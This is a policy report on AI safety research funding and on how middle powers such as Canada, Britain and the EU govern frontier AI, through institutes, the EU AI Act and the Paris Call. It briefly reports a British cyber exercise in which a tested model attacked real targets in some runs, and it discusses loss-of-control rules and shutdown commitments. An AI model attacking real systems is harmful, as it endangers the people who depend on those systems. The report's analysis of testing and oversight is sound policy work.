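The result also depends on the comparison country. Canada's share rose about 0.7 points more than the American share, but 0.1 points less than the French and 0.3 points less than the German. The method works only if the shares in Canada and the comparison country would have changed by the same amount without the programme, and these differences give little reason to believe that. The gap between Canada and Britain is also equivalent to only one Canadian AI paper in 230, so it could disappear if ETO's model wrongly labelled slightly more papers from one country than from the other.

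### What else could explain the growth

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a narrower count of papers at three machine-learning conferences, gives yearly figures for safety's share: 1.0% in 2022, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. Public grants for safety research came too late to explain most of this rise. When the share jumped in 2024, CIFAR had not yet awarded a safety grant and Britain's Alignment Project did not exist. The US National Science Foundation had begun its programme, but the programme funded only 11 projects.

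ChatGPT fits the timing much better. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and researchers then needed months to run experiments, write papers and get them through review. ChatGPT also gave them a new kind of system to study. ETO counts more than 130,000 papers on large language models between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 886%. Some safety research would have followed even if researchers had been no more worried than before, since people who study language models also study how they fail.

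Philanthropy also helped. The conference papers credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) 120 times, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. That is only about 5% of the safety papers, but the foundation's true effect is probably larger because it also funds training programmes, and people who entered the field through them may not mention it in their papers years later.

Hiring by frontier developers shows up in authors' affiliations. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even with no overlap, the three companies would account for at most a tenth of the total. Affiliations don't show that company researchers also advise students and release models that outsiders can test. But hiring can also reduce university research, because a professor who joins a company may publish less.

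Researchers' own alarm is the hardest cause to measure. Yoshua Bengio says that ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously, and others may have had the same experience without writing about it. About three-quarters of the conference papers have no detected link to a safety organisation or funder. That could reflect growing concern among researchers, but it could also reflect researchers choosing a subject that conferences had started to accept.

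Part of the rapid growth in the narrow count may come from a change of vocabulary. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in that count, with 657 papers. It overlaps with the older field of explainable AI, which the analysts don't count as safety. Stanford HAI uses a broader definition and finds that the share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences has stayed at about 8% since 2019.

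The code used for the conference count is public and searches acknowledgements for the names of safety funders. A ministry could add the names of its own grants to find the papers they funded. That wouldn't prove that the research would not have happened without the grants, but it would give evaluators a list of papers to examine.

### Who pays for safety research

Philanthropic funding has grown so quickly that public money is now a small part of the total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments to technical safety, security and training as US$168 million in 2024 and US$351 million in 2025. It expects to pass US$1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform for charitable grants, lists a dozen other funders. Public sums come from the announcements described in earlier sections:

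| Source | Amount | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies on Manifund's list, 2025 | About US$570 million | Some gaps |
| The same philanthropies, expected in 2026 | About US$1.85 billion | Partly guesses; counts some money twice |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind, per year | US$0.7–1.3 billion | Outside estimates |
| Public money in Britain, Canada, France, Australia and Singapore, with LawZero | About US$0.8 billion over several years | Omits some running costs; rough exchange rates |

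The public total includes the first £100 million for Britain's taskforce, the new £120 million for its institute and £59 million for Safeguarded AI. The largest other item is the C$300 million that Canada and Germany may give LawZero. The total excludes Japan and South Korea, but even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be less than philanthropists expect to commit in 2026 alone.

The company figures are the least reliable. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates US$400–700 million for Anthropic and US$300–600 million for Google DeepMind, but these are rough guesses, not company disclosures. It also isn't clear what should count as safety spending. OpenAI says that new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is safety spending, but it goes to monitoring models rather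 than to research that others can use. The companies' direct grants to outsiders are far smaller. An industry body's fund gave 11 recipients just over US$5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The public contribution looks larger when measured in people rather than money. The columnist Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That estimate is probably too low, but if it is even roughly right, the 100 or more technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute are a sizeable part of the field.

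Governments now have to compete with philanthropists for those people. Geoffrey Irving, whom the British institute had recruited as chief scientist, leads a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving approved US$160 million for it, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget. Philanthropists can also act faster. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved US$10 million for his institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. France committed money to its AI clusters three years after announcing them.

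Public funding may still prove steadier than philanthropy. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly US$40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That money depends on the value of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a crash in their shares could cut the funds of the organisations that scrutinise them. Governments can also cut budgets, a risk familiar to the Turing's staff, but their tax revenue depends much less on a few AI companies.

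### Which designs go with which research

Technical safety work is most common where a funder reserves money for it and employs specialists who can judge the proposals. The British institute does both. AI Singapore gets some of the same effect with a call that accepts only proposals on controlling AI agents. Access to computing and models mainly helps researchers who have already chosen to work on safety.

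Sociotechnical work depends more on who may apply and who selects the winners. CIFAR reserved one call for teams led by social scientists or humanities scholars, and a legal scholar co-directs its safety research. Britain's institute has no remit on bias and has spent far less on sociotechnical grants than on alignment.

Budgets and targets lead the institutes to commercialise. Canada, for example, provides separate money for its institutes' work with companies, and France requires its clusters to find private partners. An institute with a commercial target has a reason to meet it even if its researchers are worried about something else.

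Mila is one of several cases that don't fit this pattern. The federal government has not given it a safety mission, yet it led 46 of the safety papers in the conference count, second only to a training programme called MATS. The analysts admit that their method for deciding who led a paper favoured universities and non-profits over companies, so Mila's rank is too high. It still clearly does a lot of safety research, probably because people such as Bengio and David Krueger work there.

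Germany is a harder case because it gives its AI centres permanent money without asking for safety research, yet safety makes up a larger share of its AI papers than of Canada's or Britain's. The Technical University of Munich is ninth in the world by number of safety papers, and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch is eighth among companies. ETO's broad definition of safety includes robustness, so German industry's need for reliable machines may explain more of this than any AI strategy does.

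Singapore's result is also ambiguous. Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the country's safety institute, ranks ninth in the world for highly cited safety papers but seventh for highly cited AI papers of all kinds. The data include only seven months after the government designated the university's centre as the safety institute. The university was probably a good choice of host because it already did this research.

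Being inside a ministry doesn't determine what kind of research an institute funds. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of a ministry, as is its British counterpart, but the Canadian institute left most of its grant-making to researchers, who prioritised known harms. The Turing is formally independent, yet a minister moved it toward defence. In both cases, the people who could attach conditions to the funding had more influence over research topics than the formal structure would suggest.

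## What middle powers can contribute to governing frontier AI

Canada, Britain, France and their partners fund research and testing of AI models built mostly by American companies. They have tried to turn that work into influence by testing models together, setting conditions for selling AI in their markets, pooling money and computers, and forming diplomatic coalitions. The European Union has the strongest legal powers, and shared testing probably offers the most for its cost. But these governments still depend on the consent of the companies or the US government for most of what they know about unreleased models.

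### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses the term for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence through its market, region or rules. It counts a company as a frontier developer if the company has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in a 2025 California law. By outside estimates, neither Cohere in Toronto nor Mistral AI in Paris had done so by 30 July 2026.

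Canada's June 2026 strategy calls Cohere a frontier company. Because Canada hosts Cohere, it can tax and license the company and make rules for how it trains models, but the "frontier" label gives Canada no extra power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Schwab and colleagues argue that this shared problem explains a country's AI rules better than the country's overall power does. They ranked the twenty countries by economy, defence, computing, diplomacy and similar measures. France and Germany ranked at or near the top, yet neither has written its own binding rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Brazil ranked twelfth but has the second-largest body of such law, after the EU.

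### What twenty governments have put into law

The sample covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru and Japan. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, which they divided into 382 provisions. They also recorded when a complete search on a subject found nothing, so readers can tell a gap in the law from a gap in the research. An AI model helped extract most of the records, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results.

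Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Schwab and colleagues also asked what the provisions require:

| Question | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Who must assess large-scale risks? | A public authority in 46% of provisions; fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the result to a named authority |
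| Who must test models? | Six of 136 provisions are in binding law, and two of those bind the developer |
| What is forbidden? | 90 uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes; 56% of the bans don't say who would notice a breach |
| Who must report serious harm? | Three of 27 provisions give both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

The two laws that require developers to test their models are the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU requirement, but its detailed results include the Korean one. Canada does not require developers to report serious incidents. It has a voluntary code, but a Canadian expert told the researchers that it carries little weight because the main frontier developers haven't signed it.

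These counts describe what the rules say, not how people respond to them. A Japanese expert said that companies take a ministry's "guidance" to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. The researchers also left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished arrangements. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so well.

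### Testing models together

An institute with 30 people can't test every important model in every language. The international network of safety institutes lets its members divide the work. In the network's multilingual testing exercise, each country could supply speakers of its language who would notice dangerous answers that a translation tool misses.

Pooling also makes the results more reliable. Britain ran its cyber exercise 43 times on Claude Mythos 5 and could estimate only that the model attacked real targets between 11% and 35% of the time. If four institutes had each run the exercise 43 times and found the same overall rate, the range would have narrowed to between 16% and 28%. This works only if all four use the same tools, instructions and scoring. If one gives the model internet access and another doesn't, an average of their results means very little, so the network's work on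 common methods is worth doing.

Governments share published evidence through the International AI Safety Report. The report has influenced other agendas, including CIFAR's safety programme and the Singapore Consensus, and Schwab and colleagues drew on it to define loss of control. Laws that governments passed because of it are harder to find. Because the report reviews published evidence, it also can't include results that companies keep private.

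The main weakness of shared testing is that usually nobody is required to act on the results. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Private testing groups report similar problems, saying that companies give them inconsistent access and only days to test a model when they would like weeks.

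A tester without legal powers could send its findings to a regulator that has them. The European AI Office can demand information from a developer, run its own tests, require changes, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. If Canadian researchers found that a model helped people make a dangerous pathogen, they could tell the office, provided their agreement with the company allowed it. But the larger partner would tend to choose the priorities and methods.

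Governments could also give their own test results legal force, as Australia plans to do. Schwab and colleagues think this is the shortest step from these countries' current governance to binding governance, and any country can take it without waiting for an international agreement.

Britain and Canada have chosen a smaller step. According to the Cabinet Office, their renewed partnership of October 2026 covers regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, common security standards that each country would recognise, and possible coordinated tests. It also provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

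### Conditions for selling AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations carries this risk, though its developer can argue otherwise. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can impose fines. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with $5\times10^{25}$ operations would therefore be subject to the European duties but not the Korean ones.

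Supporters hope that such rules will change models everywhere, as European privacy law led many companies to rebuild their systems worldwide. Whether that happens depends on costs. Suppose it costs a company $c$ to apply a European safety measure to its model everywhere and $d$ to make a separate version for Europe, and that leaving Europe would cost it $R$ in lost profit. The company will change the model for everyone only if that is the cheapest option:

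$$c<d \quad\text{and}\quad c<R$$

If the EU asks only for documents, $d$, the cost of treating the EU separately, is tiny. A company can write a long risk report for Brussels and a short one for everyone else while selling the same model to both. If the EU requires a change in how the company trains the model, a separate version could cost many millions, and it would be simpler to change the original. Schwab and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute between those who think AI compliance is easy to split by market and those who think signatories will apply the EU's code of practice everywhere because it deals with the model itself.

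The code binds only the companies that sign it. A 2026 amendment removed the European Commission's power to give it general force, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect. The technical standards that would give companies a firmer way to prove compliance don't exist yet. The AI Office is also short of staff. It has hired outside help, including the American testing group METR, which advises it on measuring the risk that people lose control of a model.

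A company can also ask Washington to get the rule dropped, an option the formula leaves out. This is a large part of the argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Leicht concedes that the code's safety chapter is an effective tool, but he expects the EU to back down whenever a requirement becomes a real burden, because companies can turn to the US government and use their own economic weight. He also doubts that the transparency the EU obtained is worth much more than what Californian law already provides.

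The EU could answer by enforcing one burdensome rule against one large American company, but it has had little time to do so, since experience with these provisions is only beginning. Leicht's comparison with California also understates the EU's powers. The Californian law makes developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, whereas the European office can examine a model itself and take it off the market. The office would have less power over a model that a company only uses internally.

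### Pooling money and computers

The clearest joint research project is Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it seven months after they launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. Safety research suits this kind of cooperation because the results are useful to both countries even if all the researchers work in Montreal, and a method that works can be published for everyone.

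In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht made an educated guess that a joint frontier model would cost about US$500 billion over four years. That is more than 2,000 times the LawZero commitment. If Canada paid a tenth of it, its share would be about 30 times the total funding in its June strategy. Leicht thinks a group of rich democracies could afford the project on paper, but he doubts that any finance ministry would agree to it, because nobody can say who would buy the model and the United States could press the partners to stop.

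Some people propose a cheaper version, an openly available model that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht objects that this model would give criminals every dangerous ability a few months after an American company developed it, and would undercut the companies whose cooperation the partners need. The first problem should worry anyone who wants middle powers to make AI safer, while the second is commercial.

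He himself suggests trading computing capacity for access to models. A country would help an American company build a large data centre, ideally with a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, and the company would promise in writing to sell its models there on the same terms as in the US. If the US government later wanted to cut off the country's access, the company would have a contract to protect and therefore a reason to lobby against the cutoff.

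The record so far is thin. Leicht reports that a technology deal between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when the American side brought food standards into the talks, and that OpenAI went back on part of its plans for data centres in Britain and Norway. A promise of equal treatment would not have helped anyone when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because, according to Leicht, American customers lost it too.

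Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole bargain in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She objects mainly to the idea that Europe should make almost any concession to get frontier models, including cheap energy and easier permits for American companies, and less to the idea that it needs them. She also replies to Leicht's later proposal that European industry should combine its data and expertise with American models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she predicts that this would only leave Europe more dependent.

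She is right that a data centre gives a country limited power over its tenant, since the company owns the models and can switch them off. But hosting one at least gives the country something to negotiate with, and it could ask for more access than customers get. If Canada wrote into a hosting contract that its safety institute may test each new model for a month before release, the data centre would contribute to safety as well as to the economy. Leicht expects that this level of access would also require security arrangements acceptable to Washington.

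Forethought, a research organisation, lists tougher bargaining tactics, such as threatening to sell chips and the machines that make them to China instead of the United States. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today. Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real power, but thinks using it would be economic suicide.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

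President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed the same governments plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and the same companies except Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain the additions.

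The wording differs slightly too. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text leaves it out. These are the main promises:

| Who | Promise | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Build a common framework for testing models and managing risk | No date |
| Everyone | Publish test results in a standard format and in a shared public collection | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
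| Everyone | Comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities | Depends on what each country adopts |
| Everyone | Share information on serious incidents and early signs of harm | No deadline; a joint mechanism is only to be explored |
| Governments | Give whistleblowers confidential channels without fear of retaliation | They must have reasonable grounds |
| Governments | Make clear in law who is liable for large-scale damage | They only "recognize the need" |
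| Companies | Disclose what models can do, their limits and known risks | No format or deadline |
| Companies | Support tests by independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Companies | Be able to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Only operations within their control |

None of this is enforceable through the declaration, which sets no penalties and gives nobody the power to check compliance. Schwab and colleagues say a working duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The Paris Call has a rough trigger, "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and asks that information be "timely". It does not specify whether a company should tell its own government, every signatory or another company, and it sets no consequence for failing to report.

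The promise of strict compliance could become the most important one, because a national authority can turn it into law by writing a standard. Some of that law exists in the EU and South Korea, but Canada will have almost none until Parliament acts.

The companies' promise on shutdowns is more specific than most. It covers models in training and in internal use, which are hard to cover with rules about selling AI. An inspector could ask a company to show that it can stop a model and to say how long that takes. The declaration doesn't require this, but a signatory government could request it and publish the answer.

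CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the signatories didn't agree on any shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, doubts how much the commitments can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

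A defender could reply that voluntary promises sometimes become standard practice. Companies agree to publish test results, customers come to expect them, a regulator copies the format, and after a few years a company that refuses looks suspicious. That could happen here, but the sceptics will have been right if the shared collection of test results is still empty in November 2027.

Britain could push the process further when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help other middle powers cooperate. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, any text that all members accept would probably be weaker than the Paris Call, but it would cover the countries that matter most.

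### Could a treaty follow?

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Schwab and colleagues found that existing national bans mostly could not supply the wording for such an agreement. Countries ban sexual images of children or covert manipulation because older laws already covered the same conduct. Among all 127 prohibitions, they found only one on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on cyber-attack abilities. No ban sets a measurable level of ability at which it takes effect.

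Even governments that share a worry about losing control of AI address it in incompatible ways. Under an Emirati text, AI must not hurt or deceive people on its own. The Australian state of New South Wales asks agencies about limits on self-copying and real-time off switches, and India wants a human to approve critical actions. A negotiator would struggle to say when a particular model had broken all three.

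The only binding international treaty on AI so far, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, covers AI systems in general and puts no specific duty on the makers of general-purpose models. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in negotiating it.

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign against superintelligence, have described what middle powers might have to do to force a halt to its development. According to Leicht's summary of their paper, these countries would have to be ready to threaten an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht admires the organisations' honesty but considers the plan unworkable, because it could not be reversed and each country would gain by deserting the others. It is hard to imagine Canada's or Germany's parliament approving it.

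Middle powers could play a more modest role if the United States and China wanted an agreement themselves. Each would need to know that the other was complying, and neither would trust the other's inspectors. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about US$10 million, suggests that middle powers could verify such a deal as neutral parties. Engineers are working on ways to confirm how much computing went into a model without revealing the model. A country with trained testers and decent relations with both sides could offer to run these checks. Allies of the United States, such as Britain and Canada, might not seem neutral to China. Singapore, where American and Chinese scientists agreed on research priorities in 2025, may be better placed.

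### Leicht's alternative

Leicht thinks trying to influence American and Chinese developers from outside is a mistake. He argues that such influence worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with European privacy law, because mid-level officials could then settle the details and companies adapted before anyone objected. Now that AI is a matter of national power, he sees no way a US government of either party would accept foreign limits on it.

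He also believes the attempt does harm. Safety advocates in Washington have to defend themselves against the charge of wanting to import European rules. Middle-power governments grow wary of advisers who ask them to use their limited influence for the good of the world. The people and money that go into treaties also aren't available for other work.

Leicht would rather safety specialists helped their own countries cope with AI as it arrives. The EU can't control an American model that helps criminals, but it can pay for better defences against them. The United States could tax the companies whose AI replaces its workers and use the money to compensate them, whereas a country without such companies would lose the jobs and the revenue. Frightened countries might also start conflicts or try to cut off the chip supply, which would make the development of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone.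 If middle powers become stronger by looking after their own interests, he adds, they may one day influence AI development after all.

Schwab and colleagues take Leicht's criticism seriously but point out that governments have mostly done what he recommends. The great majority of their rules apply to people who buy, deploy or distribute AI, and few apply to developers. But Leicht was writing mainly to safety advocates, so his complaint about what they lobby for could still be correct.

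Events since January have tested his claim about public attention. Australia's government had no mandatory rules for frontier AI, but began planning some after the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call. Attention evidently makes some governments bolder, but it may also make Washington more hostile. Nobody will know which effect is stronger until a country like Australia passes its law and an American company objects.

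The choice he describes is also less stark for public institutes than for campaigners. A team that discovers how a model breaks into hospital software can warn both the hospitals and the developer. The same people and computers serve both purposes, so a government can fund them out of national interest and still contribute to global safety. His point about wasted effort applies much more to treaty campaigns, which produce little of use at home if they fail.

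Some countries would find it hard to follow his advice, because a bargain over data centres or chips requires money, reliable power or a place in the supply chain. Nigeria has more than 200 million people who will live with the effects of frontier AI, but it has much less to trade than Germany. A seat in a shared testing network or a treaty negotiation may therefore matter more to countries like Nigeria than to Germany.

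### When companies told Washington first

A disclosure in December 2026 showed how unequal access can be. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

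Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster switch to newer encryption standards, which don't share the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their messages.

Britain has the best-staffed AI safety institute of any middle power, but its cyber agency heard about the discovery from the Americans, through an old intelligence relationship. According to the news site The Record, the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat. Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance and might expect similar treatment, but Germany, Japan and South Korea are outside it.

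There were good reasons to tell few people. If each government that knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, telling the nine on the Dutch list of Paris signatories carries a 17% risk of a leak. A leak could have let criminals or hostile states read protected messages before anyone switched to the new standards. Most organisations also don't need the details to protect themselves. A Canadian bank can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. This is the kind of defensive work that Leicht wants middle powers to do well.

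But a government that hears about a problem late has less time to decide which systems to move first, and it has to rely on another country's account of how serious the problem is. The Paris Call didn't change that, although both companies had signed it less than a month before their statement. Signatories promise to share early signs of harm, but the text doesn't say with whom, so the companies arguably kept their promise by telling the US government.

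A market rule or a duty to report incidents would also have been little help, because the models were not on sale and nobody had yet been harmed. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions. A middle power that wants to hear about the next such discovery directly would have to ask for this in advance, in a law or in its agreements with the companies, and show that it can keep the information secret.
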